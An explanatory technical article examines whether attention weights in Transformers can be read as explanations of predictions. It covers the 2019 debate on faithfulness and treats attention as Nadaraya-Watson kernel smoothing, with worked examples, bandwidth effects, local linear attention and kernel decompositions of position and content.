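# Can Attention Weights Be Read as Explanations? Attention as a Kernel Smoother and the Limits of Reading Its Weights

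## Attention weights and the claim that they explain predictions

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, uses attention to pass information from one part of a text to another. At each position, it computes non-negative attention weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average vectors from the positions it can draw on. Papers and software tools often display the weights as a heat map, with darker shading on words with larger weights, and readers tend to take the darkest words as the reasons for the model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this reading. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to some of Jain and Wallace's tests. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still described the matter as contested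 in July 2026.

### A weighted average, step by step

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector for "bank" is at first the same whether the text is about a river or a loan. Attention lets the surrounding tokens change it. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three more, called its query, its key and its value. To update one token's vector, the model compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it may draw on and averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys score higher against the query.

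The terms "query", "key" and "value" come from databases. In a table where key 2 holds the value 10 and key 5 holds the value 20, an exact lookup returns 20 for the query 5 and nothing for the query 4. The textbook section *Queries, Keys, and Values* uses this case to introduce a soft lookup, which weights every record by how close its key is to the query and returns the weighted average of the values. For the query 4, it returns about 19.5. The result now changes smoothly with the query, which neural networks need because they learn by gradient descent.

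Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, score a query against a key with the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For a query $q$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$, where queries and keys have $d$ entries, the weights $w_i$ and the output $o$ are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i w_i v_i .$$

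The left-hand formula is the softmax function. Taking exponentials makes every score positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so without this scaling a typical score with 64 entries would be around 8 in size. Differences that large would put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax then becomes too flat for training to make progress.

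A case with $d = 1$ is small enough to compute by hand. Let the query be 1, the keys 0, 1 and 2, and the values 10, 20 and 30.

| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 30 | 19.96 |
| Sum | | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 25.75 |

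Each increase of 1 in the score multiplies the weight by 2.718. The output is 25.75. A heat map for this query would show one dark token, one grey and one nearly white.

### Heads and layers

Each layer of a Transformer runs this computation several times in parallel on the same tokens. Each run has its own query, key and value matrices and is called a head. The 2017 model used eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix, which returns a vector of the original length, 512.

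The layer then adds this result to the token's existing vector. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the earlier vector forward through the network without an attention weight. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, again with a residual connection, and the next layer repeats the procedure on the updated vectors. Models that generate text also mask the tokens after the current one, which gives them a weight of exactly zero.

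The 2017 encoder stacked six such layers. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Its 5,120 heads produce 5,120 different heat maps for a single text.

The attention formula is still in use. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) give it as the standard form in their survey, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, and all eleven of the leading open-weight models they compared in September 2026 keep some layers that retrieve information from individual tokens. But many of these models no longer use such layers throughout. In Qwen3.8-27B, three of every four layers carry the earlier text forward in a fixed-size state that doesn't keep past tokens as separate items, so these layers have no softmax weights to plot.

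### From translation to classification

Heat maps of attention are older than the Transformer. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) translated English into French with recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a state vector after each word. Earlier systems of this kind encoded the whole English sentence as one fixed-length vector before producing any French, and their quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per English word, produced by two recurrent networks, one reading forwards and one backwards. For each French word, the system computed a new weighted average of these vectors. A small neural network scored the vectors in place of the dot product, and the same vectors served as both keys and values.

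In "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate", Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted the attention weights as a grid of English words against French words. For "European Economic Area", translated as "zone économique européenne", the plot has a bright cell where "zone" meets "Area", and the bright cells then move back to "Economic" and "European" for the next two French words. They wrote that such plots show "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important". They also noted that each English word's vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the neighbouring words. A bright cell therefore shows which position received a large weight, but the information the model took from that position may have come partly from other words.

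In translation, a reader who knows both languages can check a plot of attention weights, because most French words have an English counterpart. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization. Jain and Wallace quoted this claim three years later as a summary of the common view, but left out the qualification.

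The common view that attention weights explain predictions had spread to tasks where no input word corresponds to the output. In classification, for example, a model reads a whole document and returns one label, which has no counterpart among the document's words. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) nevertheless presented *RETAIN*, a model for patient records, as interpretable because its attention "detects influential past visits". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned greater interpretability as a possible side benefit of the Transformer.

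In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) tested their claim that attention explains predictions. They trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. The network learns a separate query for each of almost nine thousand codes, so each code has its own attention weights over the document. For 100 predicted codes, a physician read one short snippet from each of four methods, without knowing which method had picked which, and marked those that adequately explained the code as "informative" or "highly informative". The attention snippets received 46 "informative" and 22 "highly informative" marks, and the paper concludes that attention "identifies meaningful explanations for each code assignment".

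The second-best method picked the snippet whose wording came closest to the official description of the code. It received 48 and 20 marks, helped by the fact that the comparison left out cases where it found no match. This method does not use the trained network, so its snippets cannot show what the network did, yet the physician found them about as good as the top method's. The marks must therefore measure how well a passage justifies the code to a doctor, which is useful to know but different from what drove the prediction.

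### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that plausibility and faithfulness should be kept separate. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning that produced the model's output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

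Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model. They add that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by the fact that people work better with it. They imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the maps shows how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks than look for single counterexamples.

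*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that most researchers still define faithfulness informally, and it proposes a stricter definition with two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effect of interventions on the input within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that was included in the model's training.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. For attention, this claim rests on the inference, spelled out by Jain and Wallace, that a token with a high weight was responsible for the output. In their example, a classifier rates a film review containing the words "what a waste of time" as negative and puts high weight on "waste", so a reader might conclude that "waste" is largely why. Wiegreffe and Pinter see much the same underlying question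 of whether high weights on certain inputs lead the model to its prediction. They add that a person who only wants a plausible rationale is asking for less, and that such a rationale would still have some value if the inference failed.

### The model in the 2019 dispute

Both 2019 papers concentrated on a design much closer to the translation system of 2014 than to a present-day language model. A recurrent encoder reads the text in both directions and produces one vector $h_t$ for each token. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction:

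$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t w_t h_t\Big),$$

where $\theta$ holds learned parameters and $\sigma$ converts the result into probabilities. Each token has one weight, and whatever the encoder has gathered from the text must pass through this one average to reach the prediction. If attention weights are faithful explanations anywhere, a design this simple ought to be a favourable place to look.

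A Transformer has no such bottleneck, because its prediction depends on thousands of averages in sequence and residual connections carry information around every one of them. In both designs, though, the vector at a token's position may already contain information from other tokens before attention averages it. The recurrent network mixes this information in before its only attention layer, and a Transformer's earlier attention layers mix it in before each later one. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* starts from the difference between the two designs, since earlier studies mostly tested encoders on classification and provided little evidence about models that generate text.

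### Measures of importance and distance

Testing the inference requires a measure of a token's importance that does not come from the attention weights, and Jain and Wallace used two. *Gradient importance* is the rate at which the output changes as the token's input changes slightly, $g_t = |\partial \hat{y} / \partial x_t|$. They held the attention weights fixed when taking this derivative, so it measures the effect of changing a word slightly while its weight stays at the value shown in the heat map. *Leave-one-out importance* is the change in the output when the model runs again without the token. Li and colleagues had used a version of it in 2016, measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Under the stricter definition of faithfulness above, one objection to deletion is that a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

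In the worked example, deleting the third token leaves weights of 0.269 and 0.731 on the other two and lowers the output by 8.44, from 25.75 to 17.31. Deleting the first token changes the output by 1.56, and deleting the second by 1.86.

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same tokens. It goes through all pairs of tokens, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$), and for $n$ tokens without ties equals

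$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, the attention weights and the leave-one-out changes rank the three tokens in the same order, so tau is 1. Tau depends only on order, so it doesn't show that the second token has 2.7 times the weight of the first while removing it changes the prediction only about a fifth more.

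The remaining two measures compare distributions, meaning sets of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. *Total variation distance* (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p, r) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - r_i| ,$$

and Jain and Wallace apply it to the model's predictions. With only two possible labels it is simply the change in the probability of either one, so a move from 0.90 to 0.80 is a TVD of 0.10.

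For the attention weights themselves they use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD), which measures how far each of two distributions $a$ and $b$ lies from their average $m = (a+b)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i a_i \ln\frac{a_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i b_i \ln\frac{b_i}{m_i} .$$

The JSD is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), which it reaches when no token has weight in both distributions. Swapping the first and third weights of the worked example gives a JSD of 0.25. If a change moved all the attention to different words without changing the prediction, the JSD between the attention weights would be 0.69 and the TVD between the predictions would be 0.

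## Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians used weighted averages of this kind half a century before they appeared in neural networks. In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey S. Watson independently described what is now called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts a quantity at a new point from its known values at other points. It has the same form as an attention head, with the known points as the keys, the known values as the values, and the new point as the query. This match relates attention weights to concepts that statisticians understand well, such as distance and kernel width. But the match is imperfect, and some of the differences affect what a dark cell in a heat map can mean.

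### The Nadaraya-Watson estimator

Suppose an estate agent wants to price a flat of 70 square metres from a list of recent sales. The simplest method copies the price of the flat closest in size. Averaging the five closest flats uses more of the list, but it counts a flat of 55 square metres as much as one of 69. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in the notes *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, gets from here to kernel smoothing in one step. Take a kernel $K(q, k)$, a non-negative function that scores how similar two points are, and use its scores as weights:

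$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(q, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_j K(q, k_j)} .$$

With $K(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$, the kernel smoother matches softmax attention term for term. Shalizi writes that the inventors of attention were "just re-inventing this", and credits Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) with the first published statement of the link. Their paper, *Transformer Dissection*, defines attention as a smoother with a freely chosen kernel.

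The estimator also solves a small optimisation problem. Fix a query, let $w_j$ be the kernel score of key $j$, and look for the single number $c$ that comes closest to all the values, where a miss on value $j$ counts $w_j$ times:

$$S(c) = \sum_j w_j (v_j - c)^2 .$$

The derivative is $-2\sum_j w_j (v_j - c)$. Setting it to zero gives $c = \sum_j w_j v_j / \sum_j w_j$, which is the weighted average again. In the worked example, with query 1, keys 0, 1 and 2, and values 10, 20 and 30, the scores $w_j$ are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. The best constant is 25.75, where $S$ is about 471. At the middle value, 20, $S$ is 839. If the values are vectors, the argument applies to each entry separately. On this reading, an attention weight is the relative penalty for missing one token's value. Statisticians call the method a *local constant* fit because each query gets its own constant.

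### The Gaussian kernel and the length of the keys

A standard choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $\exp(-\|q-k\|^2/(2\sigma^2))$. It equals 1 when query and key coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Softmax attention has a dot product where the Gaussian has a distance, but the two are closely related. Expanding the squared distance gives

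$$\|q-k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k ,$$

and solving for the dot product turns the attention kernel into three factors:

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|q-k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\|k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big) .$$

The first factor is a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma^2 = \sqrt d$. The last depends only on the query, so it is the same for every key and cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. The middle factor grows with the length of the key. It cancels only if all the keys have the same length, so attention is Gaussian smoothing only in that case. The keys in the worked example have lengths 0, 1 and 2, so the middle factor does not cancel there.

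| Token | Key | Distance to query | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian weight | Key-length factor | Product | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.090 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.452 | 1.649 | 1.649 | 0.245 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 7.389 | 4.482 | 0.665 |

On its own, the Gaussian kernel gives the most weight to the second key, which equals the query, and equal weight to the other two, so the output is 20. Including the length factor shifts most of the weight to the third key and raises the output to 25.75. Shalizi asks that a kernel be largest when its two arguments are equal. He later offers the exponential of a dot product as a possible kernel, but it fails that condition in this example.

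The effect can be sizable in a real head. If a key has 64 entries, each with variance 1, its length is typically about 8. A key that is 10% longer but equally far from the query receives 2.3 times the weight.

Ilin, Sushko and Krishna (2026), in *DiScoFormer*, prove a general form of this identity in which a matrix defines the distance, and they describe the key-length factor as the only obstacle to exact Gaussian smoothing. Many developers of large models already remove most of this factor through query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard length, because it stabilises training. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, offer the identity as the missing justification for this step, which they call mathematically necessary for softmax attention to be a proper local constant fit. However, only the keys need a common length, because the query's factor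 cancels whatever the query's length. The identity also explains what normalisation does to the formula, but not why it stabilises training. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, consider the step dispensable and suggest that the leftover factor can serve as a signal of a token's position in the text.

Adding one entry to each vector also removes the factor, without any rescaling. If each key's second entry is its squared length, the keys become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the query's second entry is −½. With the scaling left at 1, the scores are now 0, 0.5 and 0, and the softmax weights are the Gaussian weights 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, Goel and Bartlett (2024) used a construction of this type to prove that a softmax attention block can represent a Gaussian smoother exactly, but they leave open what a trained model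 learns.

Ilin and colleagues have some evidence on the second question. They trained a small Transformer of about 800,000 parameters to estimate a probability density from a sample of points, a task for which statisticians have long used Gaussian kernels. Averaged over its eight heads, the attention in the first layer agreed very closely with normalised Gaussian weights, but individual heads differed. Three concentrated on points at close or middle range, one on distant points, and four on points in particular directions. Density estimation favours Gaussian-like attention because nearby points are the informative ones, which is often not the case in text.

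### Bandwidth and temperature

The textbook section *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows how the bandwidth $\sigma$ affects an estimate of a curve from 40 noisy observations. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the estimate follows the noise in individual points, and with $\sigma = 2$ it flattens towards a horizontal line. With $\sigma = 0.5$ it follows the true curve well except near the two ends. As the bandwidth approaches zero, the estimate approaches the value of the nearest observation, and as the bandwidth approaches infinity, it approaches the average of all the observations. In the heat maps, the narrow kernel puts its weight in a thin band around the nearest observations, while the wide kernel gives no observation more than about 0.05, twice the weight it would get if all were weighted equally.

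A softmax has a *temperature*, a number that divides all the scores before exponentiation. For a Gaussian kernel the temperature is $\sigma^2$, so a low temperature means a narrow kernel. The attention formula divides the scores by $\sqrt d$, which corresponds to a bandwidth of about 2.8 for heads with 64 entries, but the effective bandwidth also depends on the query's length. Multiplying a query by $c$ multiplies all its scores by $c$, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $c$. A statistician would usually pick one bandwidth for the whole data set, for instance by leaving out each observation in turn and checking how well the rest predict it.

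In the worked example, doubling the query to 2 changes the weights to 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867 and the output to 28.51. With a query of 10, the third token has practically all the weight. By contrast, as a Gaussian smoother centred on the original query, 1, narrows, its weight moves to the second key and its output stays at 20. When keys differ in length, sharp attention selects the key with the largest component in the query's direction, which may not be the nearest key.

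*Queries, Keys, and Values* measures how widely a query spreads its weight by the effective number of keys, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. This number ranges from 1, when one key has all the weight, to the total number of keys, when they share it equally. In the example, it is 1.96 under attention and 2.82 under the Gaussian kernel. If the values are measurements with independent noise, the variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by the effective number of keys. A wider kernel averages out more noise but also includes points that are less like the query.

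The contrast in an attention heat map therefore depends on the length of the query vector as well as on how the keys compare. A longer query vector makes the darkest cell darker without changing how the tokens rank by weight.

### Differences from statistical smoothing

A statistician normally chooses the kernel before looking at the values. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) makes this the main contrast with attention, which learns its measure of similarity from the outcomes it is trained to predict, whereas Nadaraya-Watson weights depend only on distances between inputs. Training can thus give two tokens a high similarity score even if they have little in common, because one helps interpret the other. *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives the example of a verb that needs its subject from several tokens away. This difference supports reading the weights as relevance, at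 least in part. However, attention learns its measure of similarity over the whole training corpus, which doesn't guarantee that the weights reflect relevance in any single text.

The learned kernel is also asymmetric. A flat of 60 square metres is as close to one of 70 as the other way round, but attention multiplies the querying token's vector $u$ by one matrix and the other token's vector $v$ by a different one. The score amounts to $u \cdot M v$, where $M$ combines the two matrices. Take the matrix

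$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the tokens $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. When $u$ is the query the score is 1, and when $v$ is the query it is 0. A verb can look for its subject while the subject looks elsewhere.

Much of the theory of kernels in machine learning rules out this asymmetry, because it requires a kernel to be symmetric and *positive semi-definite*. The second condition means that the table of scores between any set of points has no negative eigenvalues. A kernel that meets both conditions is always a dot product in some (possibly infinite-dimensional) feature space, and many methods rely on this. Tsai and colleagues explicitly drop both conditions. The smoothing formula still works, because it only needs scores that are non-negative and not all zero, but results that depend on the stricter definition may not hold for attention.

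An attention head also smooths data that the model itself produces. It computes its keys and values from the same token vectors, using matrices trained together, and there is no true value at the query against which to check the output. When a kernel smoother estimates the price of a flat, the observed prices exist before anybody chooses a kernel, and the estimate can be right or wrong. Under suitable conditions, the Nadaraya-Watson estimate approaches the expected value at the query as observations accumulate and the bandwidth shrinks. It is hard to say what that expected value would be for a head in a language model.

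The model builds its own keys and queries, so their coordinates are not fixed, and what counts as "near" or "long" depends on the coordinates used. Shalizi points out that the matrices behind the scores are not uniquely determined, because the vectors can be changed and the matrices adjusted to compensate, leaving every prediction the same. Adding the same vector to all the keys also leaves the weights unchanged, since it changes every score for a given query by the same amount. The three versions of the worked example below all have attention weights of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

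| Query | Keys | Scores | Nearest key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Second |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | Third |
| 0.5 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 2 | First |

Any of the three tokens can have the key nearest the query without changing the heat map, so a large weight does not by itself show that a key is close. Forcing the keys to have the same length removes most of this freedom, and a larger weight then means a smaller distance.

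Shalizi also objects to the name "attention", which he calls at best a joke. He argues that human attention is selective and depends on the state of the organism, while the formula gives some weight to every available vector and depends only on similarity. His point about state is a bit harsh on a full Transformer, where the query reflects what earlier layers have computed. His point about selectivity is a fair warning about heat maps, since a nearly white cell still stands for a positive weight. Shalizi adds that calling attention kernel smoothing does not diminish the engineering, because researchers worked on kernel methods for years without achieving anything like a modern language model.

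### A layer as a regression of values on keys

Wang, Shi and Fox get around the missing true value by treating the text itself as the data set. In their account a layer fits a function $m$ that maps each key to its value, and then evaluates it at the query:

$$m = \arg\min_{m} \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \gamma_i \, \| v_i - m(k_i) \|^2 , \qquad o = m(q) .$$

They call this *test-time regression* because the fitting happens each time the model runs, separately from training. Their motivating example is a sentence that begins "Hakuna Matata" and later repeats "Hakuna". A model that has stored the first pair of words can predict "Matata" even if the phrase never appeared in training.

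A layer is defined by the importance $\gamma_i$ of each pair, the family of functions that $m$ may come from, and the method of minimisation. Gaussian importance around the query and a constant $m$ give softmax attention with normalised keys. If all pairs have equal importance and $m$ is linear, the result is ordinary least squares. In the worked example, the best line through zero is $v = 16k$, which predicts 16 at the query. *Linear attention*, an alternative to softmax that needs less computation, omits the least-squares correction for the spread of the keys and returns $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot q) = 80$. Wang and colleagues attribute linear attention's weaker recall to this omission, and note that practical versions normalise the output to keep it from growing with the length of the text.

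Many layers with a fixed-size state can also be derived as linear fits, with varying degrees of approximation. Softmax attention instead stores every key-value pair, so its memory grows with the length of the text.

Wang and colleagues compared the fits directly by having the layers, with no learned parameters, predict the next vector in an artificial sequence of 256 vectors with 64 entries each. The rule behind the sequence changed after the first quarter. Linear attention did worst. Least squares with equal importance never recovered from the change because the early pairs still counted in full. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the early keys were unlike the later queries and so received little weight.

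The experiment confirms that the formulas behave as the derivation predicts on data with a known target. Wang and colleagues chose the keys, queries and values, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a trained head has stored under its keys. The regression view of softmax attention is in one sense always true, because a weighted average minimises a weighted squared error whatever the vectors contain. So far, researchers have used this view mainly to propose other layers.

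### Local linear attention

A constant is the simplest function to fit around a query, and it is known to fit poorly at the edge of the data. Suppose the query in the worked example is 2, at the end of the range of keys. The value stored under that key is 30, but a Gaussian smoother returns 24.96 because all the other keys lie on one side and their values pull the average down. Statisticians call this *boundary bias*, and it also distorted the textbook's best estimate near the ends of its curve. Zuo, Yin and colleagues argue that it should be common in language models because queries with many entries tend to lie near the edge of the cloud of keys.

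The standard remedy in statistics is to fit a line around each query in place of a constant. *Local linear attention* finds the vector $b$ and the matrix $W$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j \,\| v_j - b - W(k_j - q) \|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 ,$$

and returns $b$, the height of the line at the query. The weights $w_j$ are the exponentials from softmax attention, and $\lambda$ penalises steep lines. If $\lambda$ is very large the slope vanishes and softmax attention comes back. With $\lambda = 0$ the method recovers the rule $v = 10 + 10k$ behind the worked example and returns 20 for the query 1 and 30 for the query 2.

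The output is still a weighted sum of the values, with weights that add up to 1, but the weights can now be negative. For the query 3, which is outside the range of the keys, the weights are −0.087, −0.826 and 1.913, and the output is 40, which matches the rule. Softmax attention returns 29.48 for this query and can never exceed 30, because an average with non-negative weights stays within the range of its values.

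Zuo and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the squared error for $n$ independent pairs with noisy values, where keys have $d$ entries and each method uses its best bandwidth. If the true function is not linear, the error of a single global line never falls to zero. If the function is also steep enough at the boundary, the error of the local constant fit shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, and that of the local linear fit shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. The difference between these two rates is small for keys of realistic size. With $d = 64$, doubling the number of pairs cuts the error by about 3% at the first rate and 4% at the second. Also, tokens in a text are not independent draws, and nothing ensures that a trained head uses the best bandwidth.

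The experiments show larger differences. In one, sequences of 1,024 pairs followed a linear rule that switched from segment to segment. MesaNet, a layer that solves the global least-squares problem, performed best until the first switch, and local linear attention performed best afterwards. Local linear attention improved as each segment went on, while softmax attention did not improve with more pairs. Its lead also grew with the dimension of the data. This task favors local linear attention because the rule is linear within each segment. But small trained models with local linear attention were also the most accurate at recalling which symbols had been paired earlier in a sequence, a task with no built-in linear rule. At keeping track of items that repeatedly swapped places, these models did about as well as those with softmax attention, as Zuo and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds.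 The method solves a system of equations for every query, which makes it slow and numerically delicate, and Zuo and colleagues did not test it in a large language model.

Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Parallax*, reduced the computation it requires enough for that. Their layer keeps the softmax average and subtracts a correction based on how values vary with keys around the query. It gets the strength and direction of the correction from one additional learned matrix instead of solving the equations. They trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 79 and 157 billion tokens, starting from the Qwen-3 architecture, which normalises queries and keys. The table below compares them with ordinary Transformers on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and on average accuracy over nine benchmarks. AdamW and Muon are two training algorithms.

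| Parameters | Training algorithm | Perplexity, softmax | Perplexity, Parallax | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, Parallax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | AdamW | 25.30 | 25.01 | 52.6% | 52.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Muon | 23.43 | 22.25 | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 1.7 billion | Muon | 18.11 | 17.08 | 61.4% | 62.5% |

Under Muon, the gain is modest but consistent. Giving the smaller Transformer an equal number of extra parameters closed little of the gap, and a version of Parallax limited to the same amount of attention computation kept most of its advantage. Under AdamW, the gain nearly disappears. When Zuo and colleagues added a gate that could scale down the correction, training with AdamW reduced it to about a quarter of its full strength. The benefit of fitting a line therefore depends on the training procedure in a way the statistical argument does not predict, and Zuo and colleagues leave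 the reason as an open question.

In these models, a heat map of the softmax weights would omit a large part of what the layer does. In the deepest layers of models trained with Muon, the correction can be more than eight times as large as the softmax average. The combined weights still add up to 1, but they range from about −40 to 40, so they can't be read as each token's share of the output. A token with a large negative weight strongly affects the output, but the usual white-to-dark scale can't show negative weights.

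## The parts of the smoother: features, kernel, values and mask

Local linear attention keeps the softmax kernel and changes the function that a head fits around the query. Most other redesigns keep the weighted average and change its ingredients. Tsai and colleagues wrote down a definition in 2019 that covers many of them. It treats each token as a pair $x = (f, t)$, where $f$ stands for its content and $t$ for its position. For a querying token $x_q$, a head returns

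$$o(x_q) = \sum_{x \in M(x_q)} \frac{K(x_q, x)}{\sum_{x' \in M(x_q)} K(x_q, x')}\; v(x) .$$

| Part | What it settles | Original Transformer | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature space | What describes a token | Word and place in the sequence | Row and column for images; no position for unordered sets |
| Kernel $K$ | How similar two tokens are | Exponential of a scaled dot product | Gaussian, polynomial |
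| Value function $v$ | Which vectors the head averages | Content plus position, times a matrix | Content only, times a matrix |
| Filter $M$ | Which tokens the query may draw on | All tokens when reading; the current and earlier ones when writing | Extra tokens stored from earlier text; a chosen subset |

A heat map shows the fraction in this formula but not $v$. Tokens outside $M$ appear in white, so a white cell can mean either that a token scored low or that the head never scored it.

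Tsai and colleagues varied the parts one at a time on two tasks: translating German to English on IWSLT'14, a standard data set, and predicting the next word in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained each design from five random starting points and reported the test result of the run that did best on validation data. They didn't report the spread between runs, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. The absolute scores are long out of date, but the comparisons still show what each part does.

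### Position as a sum or a product

A weighted average doesn't depend on the order in which its terms are added. If the kernel compared only content, and every token could draw on every other, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give each word the same output. The Transformer of 2017 avoids this by adding a position vector to each word's vector before the first layer. Write $s(a, b)$ for the scaled dot product between the query made from $a$ and the key made from $b$. The kernel becomes

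$$\exp s(f_q + t_q,\, f_k + t_k) = e^{s(f_q, f_k)}\; e^{s(f_q, t_k)}\; e^{s(t_q, f_k)}\; e^{s(t_q, t_k)} .$$

The sum inside the kernel turns into a product of four factors, which compare content with content, content with position (in both directions) and position with position. All four use the same two matrices, so the matrices that match a verb to its subject must also measure how far apart two words are. Tsai and colleagues suspected that this was a poor arrangement, because content and position are different kinds of information. Their alternative has one kernel for each, with separate matrices:

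$$K = K_{\text{content}}(f_q, f_k) \times K_{\text{position}}(t_q, t_k) .$$

Some earlier schemes already used a product. One multiplies the content kernel by a factor that the model looks up using the distance between the two tokens and the content of the query. Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model, computes a similar factor from sine and cosine waves. The table shows BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with human reference translations (higher is better), and perplexity (lower is better).

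| Position scheme | Form | BLEU, translation | Perplexity, WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | Sum inside one kernel | 33.98 | 30.97 |
| Look-up by distance | Product | 34.12 | 27.56 |
| Transformer-XL | Product | 33.62 | 24.10 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Product of symmetric kernels | 34.71 | 24.28 |

On Wikipedia text the products reach much lower perplexity than the plain sum. The result is weaker for translation, where the Transformer-XL scheme scores below the plain sum. Separating position from content seems to be enough for the gain in perplexity, without measuring relative distance as the look-up table and Transformer-XL do. The position kernel of Tsai and colleagues starts from the same absolute position vectors as the original Transformer and does about as well as Transformer-XL.

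Adding a position kernel changes the heat map in the worked example, which has query 1, keys 0, 1, 2 and values 10, 20, 30. Suppose the querying token comes first and the position kernel halves with each step away from it. The content kernel gives 1, 2.72 and 7.39, the position kernel gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the products are 1, 1.36 and 1.85. The weights change from 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 to 0.238, 0.323 and 0.439, and the output falls from 25.75 to 22.01. The first token now has more than twice its former weight, although its content matches the query no better than before. When the kernels are separate, we can at least distinguish the effects of content and position. The third token has 1.85 times the weight of the first, which is 7.39 for content times 0.25 for position.

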